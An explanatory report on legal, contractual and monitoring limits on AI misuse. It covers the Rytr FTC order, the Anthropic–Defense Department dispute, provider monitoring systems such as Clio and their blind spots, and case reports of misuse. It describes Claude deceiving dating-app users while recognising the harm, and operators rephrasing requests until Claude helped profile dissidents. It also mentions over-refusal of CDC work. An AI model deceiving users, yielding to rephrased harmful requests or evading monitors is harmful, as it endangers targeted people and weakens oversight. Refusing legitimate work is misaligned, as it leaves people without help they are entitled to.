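In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Rytr, a provider of AI writing tools, over a tool that drafted customer reviews. The suit was part of a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

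The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes the two charges against Rytr. The first was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this legal theory, someone who gives others the means to mislead the public is guilty too. The second was that Rytr had acted unfairly by offering a service that could produce many reviews without regard for their accuracy. The FTC noted that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and asserted that the service had "no or de minimis legitimate use", meaning next to none.

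Rytr agreed in a settlement not to offer any service dedicated to, or promoted for, writing customer reviews or testimonials. The ban did not cover drafting in general, and anyone who wanted a review could still ask another chatbot to write one.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones, word processors" and anything else someone might use for a false advertisement. The majority approved the settlement in December 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and made Ferguson chairman. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back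 Innovation* (2025).

By then the FTC held that its own complaint had described no violation. It said courts had accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory in at least three situations:

- The supplier provides marketing material that is itself deceptive. Rytr had provided only a tool.
- The product is inherently deceptive. The complaint itself conceded that an honest customer could use Rytr to write a first draft and then edit it.
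- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

The FTC now also rejected the unfairness charge. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC concluded that the complaint had not shown substantial injury, or that any injury outweighed the benefits.

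The reversal has limited weight as law. No judge ruled on either decision, Rytr consented to both, and Ferguson was one of only two commissioners left to decide. The earlier commission was right to find a thousand reviews from one user suspicious, since few people have a thousand purchases to describe. But the two commissions disagreed about the share of Rytr-generated reviews that were fake, and neither had measured it.

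A provider could still be liable if it has reason to know what a customer is doing. Similarly, in English law, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to assist fraud. Supplying a general translation model falls well short of that. A provider that notices one account sending the same payment message under eleven banks' names, and does nothing, is in a weaker position. This gives providers an incentive not to examine accounts closely, since the more they look, the more they can be said to know. The "reason to know" standard reduces that incentive somewhat, because a company can't always excuse itself by refusing to look.

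### Laws against the purpose

Most fraud law applies regardless of the tool used. Under the Fraud Act, someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money or cause a loss commits a crime even if nobody believes it. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by lying over interstate or international communications. Neither law mentions AI, but both cover fraud committed with it. In 2024 the FTC also issued rules against posing as a business or government agency and against fake reviews. A shop that posts fake reviews breaks the reviews rule whether a person or an AI writing tool such as Rytr wrote them.

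A court can tell apart the two identical payment messages that no filter could, because by the time of a trial it knows who sent each message, whether they worked for the bank, and which account received the money. But a court needs a defendant, and English and American courts largely cannot reach the managers of a scam compound in Myanmar.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI more directly. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits particular practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several of the bans concern faces and other biometric data. The ones closest to ordinary language abilities cover AI systems that:

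- use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to;
- exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way;
- score people by their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

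A chatbot that courts lonely people and steers them towards a fake investment could well break the first of these bans, but a translation program used by a human scammer probably would not, because the program itself does not manipulate anyone.

The Act does less about the police force that summarises exiles' posts. It forbids inferring political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but not from what people write. If the police used the summaries to score how likely each exile was to commit a crime, the ban on profiling might apply. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service can avoid it altogether.

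Companies can extend rules like those in the EU AI Act to customers outside Europe. OpenAI's policy closely follows the Act in banning the prediction of crime from profiling and the inference of emotions at work and in education. Customers in countries with no AI law accept these bans by contract, although the penalty for breaking the contract is losing the service rather than a fine of millions.

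### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without Anthropic's usage restrictions. This raised the practical question of whether a provider can impose such restrictions on a very large customer.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The contract therefore protected a foreign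 exile's posts less than an American's.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Both versions would forbid illegal surveillance, so the surveillance clause mattered only for mass surveillance that the law allows, or might allow. Much of this surveillance could consist of reading and summarising. A government may be free to read a citizen's public posts, but it has never had the staff to read everybody's, and it no longer needs them if a model can summarise the posts.

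Anthropic based its position on this change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, asked to support Anthropic in court, arguing in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that existing law does too little to limit AI analysis of large datasets. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

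The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Pete Hegseth, its secretary, told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, change or attach conditions to important technology creates a risk to operations even if it intends no sabotage.

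#### A clause that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restriction. The California court found that the restriction was "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the system could not intervene. Anthropic would probably not have noticed if an agency had secretly used Claude to summarise millions of Americans' messages.

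The department nevertheless fought to have the clause removed. The simplest explanation is that it expected its lawyers and officials to follow a signed contract, and thought employees or auditors might expose a breach. It may also have objected on principle to a company telling the military what to do. Either way, it treated the clause as a real constraint, which an anonymous fraudster who clicks "I agree" has no reason to do.

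A restriction in a contract also interferes less with legitimate work than one built into the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. The Defense Department's contract clause did not block any requests, so the department's analysts could summarise any material for the permitted purposes.

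#### The penalties and the court cases

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude created a significant supply chain risk.

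Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair hearing and had gone beyond the narrower of the two laws. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. But the ruling left the department free to choose its suppliers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that customers and suppliers can each refuse the other's terms.

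The D.C. Circuit appeals court took the opposite view of the broader law on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides of the 2–1 decision. The majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the government, even with good intentions, because the legal test concerns a supplier's actions and not its motives. The company argued that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that it still shaped every new version through training, and that the department could not use old versions for ever.

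The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public campaigning on AI safety. On this reading, a company's right to argue against mass surveillance won't protect it if it refuses to let the government use its product for surveillance.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

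On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

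The US Department of Defense has replaced Claude, which had analysed intelligence data for it through a system called Maven. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other models. It had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre.

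A provider can forbid a large customer from using summarising for one purpose, but the customer can leave. Anthropic kept its rule and told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department no longer uses the product, so the rule no longer restrains it. This is another case of displacement, although here the customer moved openly and the government punished the supplier.

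The rule would have more effect if every leading provider had it. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 also prohibits national security customers from using its tools for mass domestic surveillance. But providers now know that Anthropic was designated after insisting on such a clause. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, which remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing.

### Who obeyed the rules

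The clearest cases of compliance involve identifiable organisations with something to lose. Developers waited for OpenAI's approval because they needed GPT-3 to run their businesses. Rytr accepted a ban on one of its products before any court had found the company at fault. The Defense Department negotiated over a contract clause that it could probably have broken in secret.

By contrast, the operators of the networks in OpenAI's reports accepted the usage policies to open accounts and then broke them. Against people like these, a rule mainly provides grounds for acting once monitoring has found them.

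The documents cannot show how many people a rule deters, because someone who reads the policy and gives up leaves no record. Suppose a provider catches 40 networks in a year. Perhaps 50 groups considered misusing its model, the rules deterred none of them, and ten escaped detection. Or perhaps 1,000 considered it, the rules deterred 900, and 60 escaped detection. The provider would publish the same number in both cases, although its rules prevented most of the misuse in the second. A rise in the count could likewise come from either more misuse or better detection.

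Comparing providers could help show whether broad rules deter honest campaigners. When Anthropic narrowed its ban on political uses in September 2025, OpenAI still forbade campaigning altogether. If broad rules do deter them, requests for leaflets and canvassing scripts should have risen at Anthropic relative to OpenAI after that date. Only the two companies have the data to check this, and even a clear rise would be evidence about candidates and their staff, who use their own names, not about people who run fake accounts.

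## How AI companies monitor accounts, and what monitoring costs

A provider can enforce its rule against fraud only after it finds the fraud, which a single payment message rarely reveals. A pattern of requests can reveal it, for example when one account has translated the same message for eleven banks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, in which a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake visits. The provider can't tell which from one click, but thousands of clicks on advertisements suggest a click farm.

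### From flagged messages to a report on an account

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score single requests or answers. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching works for images of child abuse that circulate repeatedly, but it can't detect fraud in a newly translated message.

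A classifier reduces each interaction to a score, so it can miss harm that only adds up over many interactions. It also looks mainly for the harms its developers trained it to find. Anthropic therefore added hierarchical summarisation when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction (the user's full request and Claude's answer) into a few hundred tokens. The original may contain hundreds of thousands. The summary records what the user seemed to want, any effects outside the chat, and details such as the language.
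2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report describes the kinds of use and possible harms, and cites typical interactions.
3. The model also gives the activity a harm level, using examples from Anthropic. It can flag dangerous activity that the examples leave out, and it did so when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives.
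4. A member of staff reads the reports that the harm levels single out. If an account looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

The random sample protects honest users, because the model could make an account look worse than it is by citing only its most suspicious interactions. The report on a debt collector who works for eleven banks might look much like the report on the fraudster. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need another clue, such as a sender address that imitates a bank's.

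Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. They also checked the harm levels for whole accounts against human judgement, but Sumers and colleagues give no figures for that check. The published results therefore don't show how many misusers the system misses or how many honest users it flags.

### Finding similar use across accounts

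Clio, another Anthropic system, looks for patterns across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes several features of each conversation, such as its language, and writes a short summary of the user's request.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
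3. A standard procedure called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio then arranges the clusters into broader groups for analysts to browse.

Running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Because it groups requests by meaning, Clio can find related accounts that word matching would miss. It once found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

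Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The test itself may explain some of that drop, because the harmful categories overlapped and Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples.

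Sorting conversations by topic is easier than finding fraud. Honest and fraudulent payment messages have the same topic, so Clio would probably put them in the same cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish a user's intent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. They treat its results as leads for further investigation.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its classifiers in a sample of 500,000 conversations. It compared the classifiers' flags with a Claude model's rating of how concerning each conversation was, which assumes that the model's ratings were right. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbade.

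Investigators can also link accounts through details other than the topic. In one case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt template. A shared payment card or network address can also suggest a link, but it is weak evidence by itself, since families share cards and everyone in an office may share a network address.

### Banning accounts and sharing what they reveal

People review suspicious activity at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically on the basis of Clio's clusters alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who consider a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or find a violation. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from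 opening new ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that it did this to a scam network in August 2026.

Anthropic's investigators also use tips from outside partners and public sources. *Threat Intelligence* explains that they try to work out who is behind the activity, ban the accounts, and use what they learn to improve the classifiers and policies. Google's strategy against misuse also includes monitoring, and its threat analysts publish reports on Gemini accounts they have disabled.

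Monitoring can target misuse only as accurately as the rules define it. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed before the 2024 US elections was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic banned all campaigning at the time but has since narrowed the rule, so it may now allow some of what it then counted as misuse.

A banned fraudster can move to another provider, which is one reason for companies to share findings. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that misuse is seldom confined to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. In October 2025 it listed the industry groups Frontier Model Forum and Tech Coalition among its partners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The report also includes indicators, technical traces such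 as web addresses that others can search for.

Sharing indicators, such as a fake bank's web address, can help even when a fraudster switches to a downloaded model, because an email service can block the address no matter which model wrote the message. But sharing can also spread mistakes, and an honest user could lose more than one account if several companies act on the same wrong accusation.

### Who can read the conversations

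When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of both its conversation summaries and its cluster descriptions. Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes any cluster description that still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

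For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and lets investigators trace results to individual accounts, because they couldn't ban anyone otherwise. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and some of them may read flagged conversations. The privacy results from the research version therefore don't apply to users under investigation, whose privacy depends on Anthropic's access controls.

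OpenAI faced questions in 2025 after disclosing that staff read the conversations of users who seemed to intend harm to others. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that the outlet asked whether this meant OpenAI would scan every conversation. In 2026, OpenAI said that automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour "at scale" and that people then review what the systems flag. Software probably examines far more conversations than people do.

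Even Clio's research summaries may reveal more than Anthropic intends. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data. The attacker recovered the person's medical history from Clio's summaries in up to 65% of cases, and confident answers were almost never wrong. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

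Anthropic commented on how feasible such an attack would be, but accepted that there was a risk and said it was exploring better filters for personal details and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that three outside research groups had used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study Claude conversations. It had commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. They believe that only formal mathematical privacy guarantees would be enough.

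The attack relies on access to the summaries, so a provider could avoid much of the risk by keeping them private. It could still monitor accounts, but outsiders would learn less about how people use and misuse its models.

Privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and some produced misleading categories that were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Safety staff can check a suspicious result against the original text, which intrudes on the user's privacy but may save an honest user from a ban.

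### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The table gives the later figures, from the January and July 2026 editions of that report and from No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans that quotes Anthropic's data on appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
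| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show how much fraud Anthropic found, because they also include people who opened accounts from unsupported countries or broke other terms.

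The number of honest users among the banned is also uncertain. If people who didn't appeal in the first half of 2026 were wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes. If everyone with a good case appealed and won, it made about 42,000. Many of the accounts were probably automated, with no honest owner to appeal, which would bring the true number closer to 42,000. But some honest users may have given up or lost a justified appeal. A provider could narrow the range by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

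A clerk who loses an account partway through a job may have to wait for an answer to an appeal. According to Anthropic, users appeal through a form that they can open only while logged in to the banned account, although those with personal accounts can still export their data. No AI Lockout complains that a public post sometimes leads a company to review a case again, while ordinary users have only a form.

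### What a provider cannot see

These systems don't cover some large customers. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio if they have zero-retention agreements, under which it doesn't keep their conversations. A bank might want such an agreement to protect its customers' confidential information. The exemption makes some sense because a known company could lose its contract for misusing the service, but Anthropic would struggle to notice if one of the bank's employees used it for fraud.

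Resellers also hide the real user. Anthropic has found accounts whose owners were selling access to Claude without permission. Requests from many people then appear to come from one customer, so the provider can't easily separate a fraudster's history from everyone else's. Banning the account also cuts off the honest buyers. Criminals who steal a company's access key cause a similar problem, because their requests appear under the company's name.

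Providers also can't see how text is used after it leaves the chat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that the company banned a recruitment scammer who had used Claude to polish messages, but could not confirm that the messages had deceived anyone. Sometimes a provider doesn't see the harmful text being written either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that one group used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and that OpenAI mostly did not see the group producing campaign material.

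Operators also split work across services and rotate accounts, which leaves each provider with less evidence. When someone runs a model on their own machine, no provider monitors its use.

### When a provider tells the police

Usually only the provider and the user know about a ban. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI would consider telling the police only when reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, for privacy reasons, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

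That policy drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026, in which eight victims died. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

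OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

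Edelson, a law firm on the victims' side, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. It has also defended a high threshold for contacting the police, saying that unannounced police visits can distress young people.

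Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and another 30 followed in September, when British Columbia's government also sued. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. Under Korean law, a company in this position could face a negligence claim if it doesn't report and a privacy claim if it does. A company that screens conversations may also bear more responsibility than one that doesn't. 정 recommends that companies choose in advance who makes these decisions and by what criteria, and keep records that nobody can alter.

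OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In the first half of the year, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for user content and 620 for other user data, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there is no earlier referral figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be more informative if they showed how many referrals the police found justified.

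In 2026, Anthropic reported two users' conversations to the police within six weeks. One of the users had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for such reports.

OpenAI's published test for police referrals concerns physical harm, so it doesn't cover payment fraud. Providers share some findings about scams and propaganda with authorities, but largely at their own discretion. A bank therefore can't count on anyone telling it that its name appeared in a banned fraudster's messages.

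## Case reports of misuse that AI companies caught

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on some of the accounts it bans. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It often describes what the operators asked Claude to do, what Claude refused and how investigators found them.

### A dating service run mostly by Claude

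An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, although it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

The studio aimed the apps at users in the US. About three quarters of the profiles they swiped through were AI personas. Messaging and matching used up an allowance, and users bought in-app coins to refill it, so the studio earned more the longer a persona kept someone talking. The other profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude couldn't, such as make live video calls. Another company's model suggested three replies to these workers, and they tapped one.

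Claude supplied ordinary conversation. The studio's instructions resembled those for an honest role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed how the studio made money or that it was deceiving the user. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress.

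The instructions did contain a clue, since they told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. A game might also ask a model to stay in character, but the model could break character when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person. This would do little harm to honest companion apps, because their users already know they are talking to an AI. The studio could have got round this safeguard by passing such questions to its paid workers, but that would have cost more.

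Anthropic banned the accounts and shared details with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio used. It doesn't report how much users had spent or whether the apps closed. The studio already bought access to Claude through resellers and used several companies' models, so it could probably have replaced Claude easily. The app stores were a greater threat to the studio, which had built a screen that appeared only while a store was reviewing an app. The studio could also hide its links to outside payment processors during these reviews.

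In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a Cambodian scam operation that had used ChatGPT for even more ordinary tasks. The operators had it translate text and write office notices. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. A notice to office staff gives an AI provider almost no reason to suspect a scam. A messaging service can notice one more easily because recipients can report the messages.

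### Dossiers on religious leaders and dissidents

A group of accounts in China used Claude to translate, summarise, draft and format dossiers on religious figures. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The users supplied material in several languages, and Claude turned it into Chinese reports that followed internal templates. Anthropic believes the accounts belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government.

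A historian of religion might also want a Chinese summary of a cardinal's remarks about China, but these templates had a section for leverage to use against the person. The users also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings, and one told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The accounts therefore contained far more evidence of purpose than a payment message does. Even so, Anthropic describes no refusals in this case.

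The AI assistant mainly saved labour. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office that uses the assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Nobody outside the unit knows how good these investigations were or what the security services did with them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the office could switch to a Chinese model, and the best Chinese models translate about as well as Claude.

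Translation mattered more in another Chinese operation, which tried to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies in real time and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked whether the messages were convincing. It also profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money troubles or separation from their families. A state security service could hire an Arabic speaker, but Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this operator was a contractor, who may have had fewer people available. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform.

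Claude declined requests in that case to help with covert interrogation and to create fake personas on a large scale. It generally refused more readily when a request made the harm obvious, and operators then asked another way. One user linked to Chinese local security services wanted a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user tried different prompts, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, it helped across many sessions without objecting.

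Claude similarly refused two Iranian security units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helped them build the software. One unit used Claude to build a browser add-on that looked like a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users. The other gave Claude 155,216 tweets to analyse and got a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

### A procurement manager's paperwork

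A procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to look for suppliers and draft requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. The goods included German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and oxygen systems for aircraft crews. The emails hid the real customers, who were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Claude also wrote tender documents and worked out the cost of routing goods through other countries.

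Anthropic says such activity is hard to catch because the requests "seem individually mundane". A hospital's purchasing department might send much the same emails. An export control officer would want to know who will use the goods, but won't learn that from a request to a supplier for a quote if the buyer lies.

However, the manager also used Claude to help write briefings for the bureau's director, which described how to avoid European trade controls by shipping through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Monitoring could connect the routine emails with these incriminating briefings because both were in the same account. A more careful manager would have written the briefings without Claude, leaving only the emails in the account.

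Anthropic banned the account and set up extra monitoring for attempts to open new ones. The ban came too late to stop anything a supplier had already sent, and the manager had described at least one order as shipped. The manager also still had the contacts, price lists and templates from the earlier work.

### What the reach of propaganda depended on

OpenAI and Anthropic grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale. A Category One operation stays within a single community on one platform. A Category Two operation appears in several places but doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category Three operation shows some signs that a real audience has picked it up. Category Six, the highest, means that a campaign has led to a policy change or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

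#### Seventy news sites with few readers

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and over 250 more fake accounts posted comments.

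Anthropic found that the fluent text drew little engagement from real people, and rated the operation Category Two. It suspects that paying customers with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo commissioned some of the articles, but could not confirm who they were.

#### A radio station in the Central African Republic

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, supplied topics and pro-Russian talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The user told Claude to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Claude also drafted contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, and it scored their articles to help the user decide whom to dismiss.

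Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out the political bias in the staff scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

Anthropic learned of the operation from INPACT, the group behind the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) had obtained invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, at a little over €20 a month each. It tied the invoices to a leading figure in the local branch of Politology, once the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group and now controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also linked its user to Politology.

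Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. But the station had an audience long before these subscriptions. An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner (2026) describes how Wagner created and funded it in 2017. In May 2024 the station published a photograph of a consultant for an American aid organisation under a headline about the arrest of an American spy, and many similar accusations followed in the region's media. The rating therefore measures the overall reach of a station that Claude helped supply with material, rather than how much Claude added to that reach.

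#### Dark Clark

In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to a Russian operation it called Dark Clark. The name comes from Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center. The operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and interfered in politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They mostly used ChatGPT for reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

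People did much of the institute's work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found over 60 articles from the institute, many containing original research. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

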